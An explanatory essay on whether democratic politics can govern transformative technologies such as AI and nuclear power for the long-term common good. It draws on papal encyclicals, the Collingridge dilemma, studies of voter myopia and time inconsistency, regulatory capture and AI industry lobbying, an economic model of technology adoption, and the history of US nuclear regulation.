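# Whether politics can govern transformative technology for the long-term common good

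## What does it mean to govern a technology for the long-term common good?

Governments shape technologies through law, public spending and treaties. They decide what people may build, who may sell or use it, and who pays when it does harm. To govern a technology for the long-term common good is to make those decisions for the benefit of everyone they affect, including people who will be alive decades from now, and to accept sacrifices today to do so. Some people think good politics can do this even with technologies as powerful as nuclear fission or artificial intelligence (AI). Others argue that elections, profits and rivalry between states keep leading governments to favor short-term national and commercial gains.

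Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 to 2025, clearly stated the hopeful view on 14 June 2024, when he spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In his prepared text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024), he asked whether the world can function without politics and answered, "No! Politics is necessary!" He then repeated a line of his own, that true statecraft shows itself when leaders in difficult times "uphold high principles and think of the long-term common good". He concluded that everyone has a duty to use AI well, "but the onus is on politics to create the conditions" for that. He also called on governments to ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose to kill without a human decision.

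### The hopeful view

The line about statecraft comes from *Laudato si'* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published nine years before the address, and it was about the environment, not AI. It follows a diagnosis that most pessimists would accept. Governments with an eye on elections avoid measures that might lower consumption or deter foreign investment, which delays far-sighted environmental policy. Francis later explains that the delay is long because governments must spend the money at once, while the results may not show "within any one government's term". He expected politicians to stay reluctant unless the public and civic institutions pressed them, and he asked that climate policy survive changes of government.

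Five years later, in *Fratelli tutti*, an encyclical on fraternity and social friendship, Francis (2020) repeated the line and said more bluntly that thinking of those who come after us "does not serve electoral purposes", though justice demands it. Because finance crosses borders and tends to prevail over national governments, he wanted international institutions with the power to impose sanctions. He also wanted states to keep the agreements they sign, and he preferred agreements among many states because he thought they protect weaker countries better than deals between two.

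Francis's successor, Leo XIV, extended the argument to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. He starts from the claim that power has shifted. States once did the most to steer innovation, but its main drivers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. In 2015 Francis described governments that could act but lacked the will. A government facing companies that control the data, infrastructure and computing power may also lack the means.

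Leo XIV also worries that laws, safeguards and institutions develop more slowly than the technology, so he defends slower adoption of AI, at times, as a form of responsible care. Politics, he writes, must be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Communities also need time to debate the values used in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. If a handful of companies choose those values, he argues, a well-aligned system will spread their moral outlook to everybody else. He asks for AI to be "disarmed", which means freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, not giving it up. He sees this mentality in commerce as well as in the military, in the race for stronger algorithms and bigger datasets.

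Both popes base the duty to look ahead on a dignity that they believe God gives to every person. A reader who rejects that foundation can still assess the rest, because the duty requires only the premise that the lives of later people matter, and the encyclicals' claims about elections, companies and states are empirical. The popes claim only that politics can look ahead, given the right institutions and enough public pressure. Neither holds that it usually does, and Francis concedes that those in power "do not find it easy".

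These accounts are weakest on how long-term governance would be achieved. Francis emphasizes courage, but a courageous politician may lose the next election to someone who drops the policy. Leo XIV is more specific, calling for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and informed users, but companies and rival states have reasons to resist all of these. Applying the climate argument to AI also requires some care, because climate policy requires people to make sacrifices now for benefits that arrive over decades, while harm from AI might come within a single term of office. Even a government with a short horizon would then have reason to act, if it saw the harm coming.

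### Some terms

A transformative technology affects economies, power or survival enough to change how societies work. The car, for example, changed where people live and how they build cities. A dual-use technology has both valuable civilian uses and dangerous military or criminal ones. Francis gave the G7 the examples of flint knives, which people used to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other, and nuclear fusion, which could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to ashes. A government that bans a dual-use technology outright loses its benefits too, but permitting it freely means accepting the dangers.

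The common good means the conditions that let all members of a community live well, rather than any one group's interest. Pope Leo XIV takes his definition from the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–1965 assembly of Catholic bishops: "the sum total of social conditions" that help people to reach their fulfilment. He adds that nobody can arrive at it by adding up individual gains. Carbon Brief's *Papal encyclical key statements on climate, energy and the environment* includes Pope Francis's example of the climate, "belonging to all and meant for all". Philosophers dispute whether a divided society has any single common good.

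The economic term "public good" is narrower than "common good". It means something that nobody can stop others from benefiting from and that one person's use does not diminish. A flood wall, for example, protects every house behind it, whether or not the owner paid, and protecting one house leaves no less protection for the others. If the wall sends the water to a town downstream, the damage there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A public good for one town can therefore work against the common good of both. Francis describes externalities on a larger scale when he writes of companies that clear forests and pay "only a fraction of the costs involved", leaving other people with the desertification and the lost species.

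Suppose ten households live behind the wall, and every 100 euros spent on it prevents 300 euros of damage, spread evenly among them. If each household contributes 100 euros, each avoids 300 euros of damage and comes out 200 euros ahead. But a household's own 100 euros saves it only 30 euros of damage, so it is 70 euros better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, the wall does not get built. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each gains more by leaving it to the others.

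Long-term decisions are harder because they require weighing costs now against benefits later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. With a yearly discount factor, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth δ^t × B today. Suppose a town council can spend 300,000 euros on a wall that would prevent a million euros of flood damage fifty years from now. If its yearly discount factor is 0.99, preventing the flood is worth about 605,000 euros today, so the council builds the wall. At 0.95, it is worth only about 77,000 euros, less than the wall would cost, so the council does not build it. Discounting can be reasonable because the future is uncertain and money can earn a return in the meantime. Short-termism means giving early costs and benefits more weight than a policy's long-run effects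 warrant.

Political economy is the study of how economic interests and political institutions shape each other and the policies that result. A political economist might ask, for example, whether the council left the wall unbuilt because riverside developers paid for its members' campaigns.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A patient government may still not know what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but people know too little about its effects to justify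 steering it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

He used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but it is hard to change how people design and use cars.

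Collingridge called what happens in between entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. People arrange their lives around it, and companies and workers acquire a stake in its survival. Genus and Stirling point out that readers who cite the dilemma often leave out the other obstacles Collingridge described. Competition between companies or states leads rivals to perfect the same design instead of exploring alternatives. Experts whose work depends on the dominant technology shield it from criticism. Very large projects, with long lead times and heavy capital costs, are the most expensive to correct. He also noticed that forecasts of growing energy demand fulfill themselves, because planners build generously to meet them and consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more.

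Politics affects even the knowledge half of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, sets Collingridge's argument beside one by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries and other natural resources. When nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and the fleet catches too much. Besides delaying decisions, uncertainty therefore gives those who profit from the technology room to argue for the answer they prefer.

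Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct: choose options whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, keep alternatives available, and prefer many small units to a few enormous ones. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that how much to spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge thought nobody could know in advance. In 1908, for example, no one could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's own answer is that prediction comes in degrees. Most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance of their effects and total rigidity, and a sensible society keeps at least some correctable options among those it develops.

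The record since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but can often be overcome. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have done best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from combustion. Coal power was deeply entrenched in the United States, yet the estimated number of deaths it caused each year from respiratory illness fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as his strongest case, has been far safer than people feared in the 1970s. Operators built precaution into equipment, procedures and training, and there were few enough plants to watch closely. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero.

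These successes have limits. Control usually came after the damage had begun, which is tolerable only where damage builds up gradually and is reversible. We can also learn little about controlling nuclear weapons from reactor safety. The same article lists kinds of risk that have proved much harder to manage: those that work through newly discovered mechanisms, those that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI looks much closer to this last group than to a coal plant. Leo XIV says that even the developers of current AI systems have only a limited understanding of how they work.

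### Three claims to test

Pessimists often argue that politics is too short-sighted to govern powerful technologies. This argument combines at least three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

One explanation for why politics neglects the long term is that voters and politicians are short-sighted. Voters reward results they can see before the next election, and politicians know this, so they spend too little on prevention. If this is right, people will reject long-term measures even when they understand them and expect the government to carry them out. If people accept such measures under those conditions, the neglect is due to something other than their impatience.

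Another explanation is that companies influence the rules in their own favor. Companies that profit from a technology have more money and expertise than the people it may harm, and a much stronger reason to follow the details of a bill. If this explanation is right, we would expect rules to match what the industry wants even where most voters want something else. More patient voters would not solve this problem, because companies put pressure on legislators and regulators where few voters are watching.

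The remaining claim is that states cannot trust each other. Two governments may both prefer that neither build a weapon, yet both build it because neither can be sure the other won't. Long-term thinking may even make this worse, since a government that thinks fifty years ahead has more reason to fear falling permanently behind. If mistrust is the obstacle, agreements should fail where states cannot check on each other and hold more often where they can.

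## Are voters and politicians short-sighted?

In a 1975 article, *The Political Business Cycle*, the American economist William Nordhaus gave the best-known account of how elections shorten a government's horizon. Many economists at the time believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Nordhaus assumed that politicians want only to stay in office, and that voters judge them by the economy's recent performance without noticing that politicians exploit this. Under these assumptions, the government's best strategy is to stimulate the economy before an election, so that unemployment is falling when people vote and the inflation comes later. After winning, it uses austerity to bring inflation down. This raises unemployment, but voters have forgotten by the next campaign. Looking back at the theory, Nordhaus (1989) described a political system with a short time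 horizon that moves toward high inflation.

The argument applies to more than inflation. It implies that politicians will favor any policy with benefits before an election and drawbacks after it, and avoid any policy with the opposite timing, such as safety testing that delays a profitable technology.

The evidence for the cycle itself is weak. Dubois, who reviewed forty years of research on the theory, traces the idea to Åkerman, who showed in 1947 that short economic cycles in the United States between 1830 and 1945 were linked to the four-year presidential calendar, but had no precise explanation for the link. Later researchers confirmed that voters punish governments for a bad economy, but most found no regular rise in growth or fall in unemployment in the year or two before elections. One possible reason is that workers and companies learn to expect a pre-election stimulus and raise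 wages and prices in advance, so the stimulus has little effect on jobs. Politicians may also be unable to time a whole economy so precisely. They have much more control over their own budgets, so spending on prevention is a better test of whether elections make them neglect the future.

### Disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters or for helping people afterwards. They combined county-level data on presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, federal spending, and estimated damage from floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party,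 controlling for the damage, the party's previous result in the county, and fixed differences between counties and between election years.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When the government raised relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Using average national spending, Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal budget followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

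Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, which they counted as the three years before an election, while preparedness cost only $670 million over two cycles. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Because flood defenses keep working after that but wear out, Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% wear a year, and put the total value of each dollar spent at about $15.

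These figures are averages over the projects that the government chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13 of damage prevented per cycle, though even the lowest figure is more than the dollar spent.

Healy and Malhotra call these voters myopic, although their own tests count against the simplest meaning of the word. Relief spending had about the same effect on the vote whether the researchers counted only the year before the election or the three years before it. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The form of relief mattered more than its timing, since payments to individuals won votes and collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went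 to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to them.

Salience, the attention the public pays to an issue when judging politicians, can change this for a while. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved a measure with $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and it won majorities even in counties that would gain little from most of the work. In New Orleans, 30% of residents told pollsters in late 2006 that repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls should be one of the top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The pollsters had changed the question, so the real fall was probably smaller, but Healy and Malhotra are likely right that even Katrina's effect was temporary.

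Disaster budgets are an imperfect guide to technology policy. Floods recur and leave long records, so economists can estimate the return on a levee. A technology that has not yet caused a serious accident has no such record. Governments also control technologies largely through rules, and the immediate cost of a rule often falls on companies, not on the public budget. Voters might therefore accept a safety rule more readily than a tax for flood defenses. But a government that prevents a chemical leak, like one that prevents a flood, cannot show voters the disaster that did not happen.

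### Impatience or doubt?

People may reject a long-term policy without being impatient. Suppose a citizen cares as much about a benefit in twenty years as about one today, but thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a future government will cancel the program. The chance that it survives for twenty years is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a promised million euros is worth about 360,000 to her. To an observer, she looks the same as someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.95. Guaranteeing the benefit would change her mind, but not the mind of someone who is truly impatient.

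The political scientists Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future*, used an experiment to separate these explanations. Few researchers had studied the question, and Jacobs and Matthews had doubted, in the conference paper *Does Timing Matter*, that voters apply anything like a time discount to policies. The experiment showed that voters do discount delayed benefits significantly, but much of this bias came from uncertainty about the long term. People doubted that a policy would work as promised over so many years and that politicians would stick to it.

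Later work fits this explanation. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) argues that citizens' support for costly public investments depends on whether the institutions in charge make the promised benefits credible. In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification* (Christensen and Rapeli, 2021), people chose between hypothetical policies that differed in several features, including the number of electoral cycles before the rewards came. They showed only a slight preference for earlier rewards.

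A person can endorse a sacrifice in a survey and then vote against the politician who imposes it. Still, the surveys and the disaster study are compatible, because even voters who care about the future will not reward prevention they do not notice or do not believe in.

### Promises that governments have reason to break

Such doubts are often reasonable, because even a well-meaning government may have good reasons to abandon its plans. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone plans to do something later but prefers not to when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how this arises, with flood control as one example.

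Suppose a family can save 20,000 euros by building its house on a flood plain instead of on higher ground. Floods would do 80,000 euros of damage to the house, and a levee to prevent this would cost taxpayers 50,000 euros per house. It would be best if nobody built on the plain, since the saving is smaller than the cost of either the damage or the levee. So the government announces that it will never build a levee, and if families believe this, they stay on higher ground. But once houses stand on the plain, the levee costs less than the damage it would prevent, so a government that cares about its citizens will build it. Families foresee this and build on the plain, which leaves society 30,000 euros worse off per house.

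At every point in this story, the government chooses the best policy for the situation it faces, yet the outcome is worse than if it had made a binding commitment at the start to ban construction on the plain. Kydland and Prescott called such policy "consistent but suboptimal". It arises here even though nobody is misinformed or selfish toward later generations.

They also discussed patents. A government promises inventors exclusive rights so that they will invest in research, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everybody could copy it freely. If officials decided case by case whether to honor the promise, inventors would stop relying on it. Patent law removes most of that discretion. Safety policy can run into the same problem. A government may threaten to withdraw a dangerous product, but if thousands of businesses come to depend on it first, withdrawal may be more disruptive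 than the government will accept. A company that expects this has a reason to make its product indispensable quickly, which speeds up the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

### How a consistent group can change its mind

Even a group that makes no promises to anyone can be time-inconsistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proved that this can happen when every member is perfectly consistent, simply because some are more patient than others.

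Two people might decide together by averaging their valuations, where one has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The average weight on a benefit is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70 if it is one year away and (0.25 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.53 if it is two years away. Together, they can choose to receive 10 units of benefit each in year one or 13.5 units each in year two.

| | Today: 10 units in year one | Today: 13.5 units in year two | In year one: 10 units now | In year one: 13.5 units a year later |
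|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person (0.5) | 5.00 | 3.38 | 10.00 | 6.75 |
| Patient person (0.9) | 9.00 | 10.94 | 10.00 | 12.15 |
| Average | 7.00 | 7.16 | 10.00 | 9.45 |

Today the group plans to wait, by 7.16 to 7.0. When year one comes, it takes the 10 units, by 10 to 9.45, even though the impatient person wanted them all along and the patient person always wanted to wait. The plan changes because the impatient person hardly cares about either option while both are in the future, which lets the patient person's preference decide. Once the 10 units are available immediately, the impatient person cares enough about them to outweigh the patient person's preference.

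Jackson and Yariv showed that if a group's members differ in patience, every method of combining their preferences into a single valuation, not just averaging, will be time-inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous wishes or lets one member dictate. Majority voting can also produce cycles unless the choice of plans is very restricted. In a cycle, one majority prefers plan A to plan B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments for others who differed in patience. Three quarters of the choosers favored earlier payments more strongly when those payments were close, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

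Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that a group can keep to its plans if it changes how much weight each member's preferences get. The weights must shift over time toward the more patient members, in proportion to their discount factors. In the example, the impatient person's weight would fall from 50% today to about 36% in year one, and the group would then wait as planned, because it would value waiting at 10.2 and not waiting at 10. By year ten the impatient person's weight would be less than 1%. This may suit two heirs who divide a fortune once and leave each other alone, but it is hard to reconcile with democracy, which gives everyone an equal vote at every election. Millner and Heal accept that fixed weights may better describe decisions made by successive groups, such as generations.

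The theorem gives no estimate of how often real governments reverse themselves for this reason. In the two-person example, the plan fails only if the later benefit is between about 13.2 and 14.3 units. The group never plans to wait for a smaller benefit, and it waits as planned for a larger one. Long-term policies with very large benefits should therefore survive differences in patience, at least when people believe in the benefits.

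### A vote that binds everyone

*Cooperating with the future*, an experiment by Hauser, Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2014, tested whether people will make a sacrifice for strangers who come after them and can never repay it. The researchers recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, with each group representing a generation. A group received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the five took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

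When players decided individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but a few greedy players were enough to ruin a pool for everyone who came later. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool at that point, and none did by the fourth generation.

In another version, each of the five players proposed an amount and all received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back but did not want to be the only ones, and the share of players who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88%. In this game, restraint benefits only later groups, so a purely selfish player has no reason to vote for it. The result therefore depends on a majority that cares about later groups.

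The success of voting also depends on the result binding everyone. Hauser and colleagues ran a version in which three players followed the median of their own proposals and the other two took as much as they chose. If the three take 10 units each, 20 units remain for the other two, so a single free player who takes 20 will exhaust the pool unless the other takes nothing. Of all the generations that had a chance to play, 32% had a full pool to pass on or receive under partial voting, compared with 6% without a vote and 100% under full voting. The researchers then simulated thousands of longer games using random draws from the players' real decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. The perfect score in the live games was therefore partly due to luck, but the gap between the two systems is very large.

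The game is evidence against the claim that most people are too selfish to protect the future, but we can learn much less from it about technology policy. The players could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, so restraint cost them little, although voting still preserved most pools when the researchers made restraint more costly or a next generation less likely. More importantly, the players knew exactly how much they could take before the pool collapsed, whereas no one knows the equivalent limit for a new technology. The game also had no companies lobbying the voters and no rival group competing for the same pool.

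### When governments do invest

Outside the laboratory, some governments impose burdens today for benefits decades away. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, points out that democracies vary substantially in how willing they are to do this. This variation is hard to explain if elections alone make governments short-sighted, since all democracies hold them.

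Jacobs had looked for an explanation in his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, which compares pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions make a good test because a government can raise contributions now to build up savings for future retirees, or leave later workers to pay. Jacobs argues that a government will invest for the long term only if it meets three conditions. It must be reasonably safe from punishment at the next election. It must believe that the sacrifice will bring the intended benefit, even though long-term effects are hard to predict. And it must be able to withstand pressure from organized groups, which would usually prefer to shift the cost onto others rather than pay now for a later benefit.

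Canada managed this in the late 1990s, when the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003 and to invest the money in financial markets. In the United States, Congress waited until 1983, when the retirement fund was months from being unable to pay full benefits. It then brought forward tax increases and raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the full change applies only to people born in 1960 or later. Leaders of both parties supported the deal, so neither party could easily campaign against the other over it.

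Technology policy can use some of the same methods. Rival parties can share the blame for a costly safety rule, and a legislature can phase it in slowly if the danger is not urgent. The prediction problem is harder to overcome. Actuaries can estimate what pensions will cost for people who retire in thirty years because most of them are already working. Regulators seldom have such an estimate for a new technology while it is still easy to steer.

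## How do companies that profit from a technology shape its rules?

Jacobs found that governments invest for the long term only if they can withstand pressure from organized groups. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the best-organized groups are often small ones whose members each have a lot at stake, such as the companies in one industry.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $200 million and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $2 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Now suppose either side can shift the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points with a $10 million campaign. A ten-point fall is worth $20 million to each company, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. A ten-point rise is worth $200 million to the citizens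 together, but only $2 to each. A citizen who donates $2 pays for one five-millionth of the campaign and gets back far less than a cent, so each does better to leave it to the others. Most won't even learn that the rule exists, since reading the bill would take an hour, which many of them value at more than the $20 at stake.

Olson thought that the large groups that do organize manage it mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members something outsiders cannot get, such as cheap insurance. This fits trade unions better than environmental groups, whose donors pay for clean air that everybody breathes. His argument therefore implies that companies have an advantage over the public, but not that they will always win.

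### Regulation that companies want

In Olson's account, companies can fight a rule that would help everyone else. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that they may also ask for rules. Only the state can tax, subsidize and forbid, and an industry can profit if the state uses these powers to keep out newcomers or hold up prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. Stigler gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new company join the major carriers since its creation in 1938.

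Stigler's article is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the regulated industry's interests over the public's. The risk of capture has become an argument against regulating AI in a hurry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect people from AI may instead expose them to the effects of capture, because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

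Industries cannot always keep the rules they like. In 1978, Congress passed a law to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, although most of the large airlines objected.

### Four channels of influence

Companies can influence rules through money, expertise that the regulator lacks, job offers to officials, and the government's need for investment. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out which channels matter in American AI policy. They approached people in government, universities and civil society, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

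Companies pay for lobbyists, advertising and election campaigns. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Only four of their interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time, but AI companies' investors and executives have since put far more money into elections.

Expertise gives companies influence even over officials who want nothing from them. A regulator cannot judge a system without information that often only its developer has, and the developer chooses what to release. One interviewee complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with an AI company about technical matters to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Companies can also shape which rules officials consider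 reasonable. Some experts worried that voluntary safety policies, which companies write for themselves, would become the starting point for legislation.

An official who hopes to work in an industry later has a reason not to antagonize it now. Companies also hire former officials for their contacts. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. But strict limits on such moves may discourage engineers from applying for government jobs that need them.

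Companies can also influence rules without lobbying, as the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments need growth, jobs and tax revenue, but in a market economy they cannot order companies to invest, so officials may drop a rule they expect to drive investment away. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible example in Germany, where authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies a lighter set of laws than everyone else, and the companies use this advantage to absorb much of the economy. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but worth attention because it would be so bad.

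Lindblom's channel is the hardest to study, because a rule that nobody dares to propose leaves few traces. It should also be weaker where companies cannot easily avoid rules by moving. A carmaker can move a factory abroad, but a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever its offices are.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about information than about money. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. They mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research, often through funding or access to computing power, in 10. In nine, they said companies withhold or select information. Policymakers' deference to technology executives and companies' influence over the media each came up in seven.

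### Quiet politics

These channels work best when few voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how several European countries and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers care a lot about these rules because they may lose their jobs in a takeover, but most voters find the subject dull. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. They did worse on issues that voters followed closely, such as executive pay, because politicians could win votes by opposing them.

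Car safety in the United States went from getting little public attention to getting a lot within months. In 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and when this came out, the company's president had to apologize to a Senate subcommittee. By September 1966, Congress had passed a law authorizing national safety standards for cars.

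A scandal may be enough to get a safety law passed but not to determine what the law requires. Legislatures often leave the technical standards to an agency, which may spend years working them out. Public attention fades over that time, as it did in New Orleans within three years of Hurricane Katrina, while the companies still have staff taking part in the discussions.

### Why companies adopt too fast

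Companies' influence over the rules matters because their interests can differ from everyone else's. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show when they do. In the model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. People become more confident that the new technology is safe with every year that passes without a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students.

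A sector should switch to the new technology when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and there is a 50% chance that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology. The risk of getting stuck in the first year is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8% and the yearly risk of getting stuck to about 0.2%, while the gain from switching to the new technology has grown. A society that waits gives up some output, but it learns whether the technology is dangerous before it is stuck with it.

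The example assumes that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and that any damage in a sector would be between one and five times the sector's output. According to the formula, the least dangerous sector should then switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a few years' delay is small by comparison.

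Companies follow the same formula but count only the damage they will suffer themselves. In one version of the example, a company bears all the damage in the least dangerous sector but less than half of it in the most dangerous. It switches at the right time in the least dangerous sector, but in the most dangerous it switches after about 31 years instead of 43. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt it.

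A government could correct this with a tax equal to the expected damage that a company does not bear. In the example, the first-year tax on the most dangerous sector would be about 99% of what it could produce with the new technology. An industry facing such a tax would have a strong reason to fight it, as Olson's argument implies. The government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved safe enough, and let the others choose whether to use it. Either policy requires officials to know roughly how much damage each sector might cause, and they may depend on the companies for that information.

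The case for slow adoption depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the potential damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement in the technology becomes a reason to adopt it sooner, although some delay is still worthwhile. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn much less by waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might either speed up learning or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse. They also stress that nobody knows the true values of the parameters. The finding that companies move too fast is more robust, because it mainly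 requires that they bear only part of the damage they might cause.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

In 1957 the United States Congress limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act capped total compensation for a reactor accident at $560 million. Private insurers would provide $60 million, the most they were willing to offer, and the government would provide the rest. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year had estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of damage to property, so victims could have recovered at most 8% of their losses. Congress wanted reactors, and manufacturers had said they would not risk building them without protection. Lindblom later described this kind of government dependence on business. Congress meant the act to be temporary but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, although reactor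 operators must now collectively cover far larger sums.

The commission had conflicting duties. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents. When its researchers updated the accident study in the mid-1960s and got even worse figures, the commission withheld them from the public until 1973. In small-scale tests around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor core, yet the commission kept licensing reactors under interim rules. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and for development to a separate agency.

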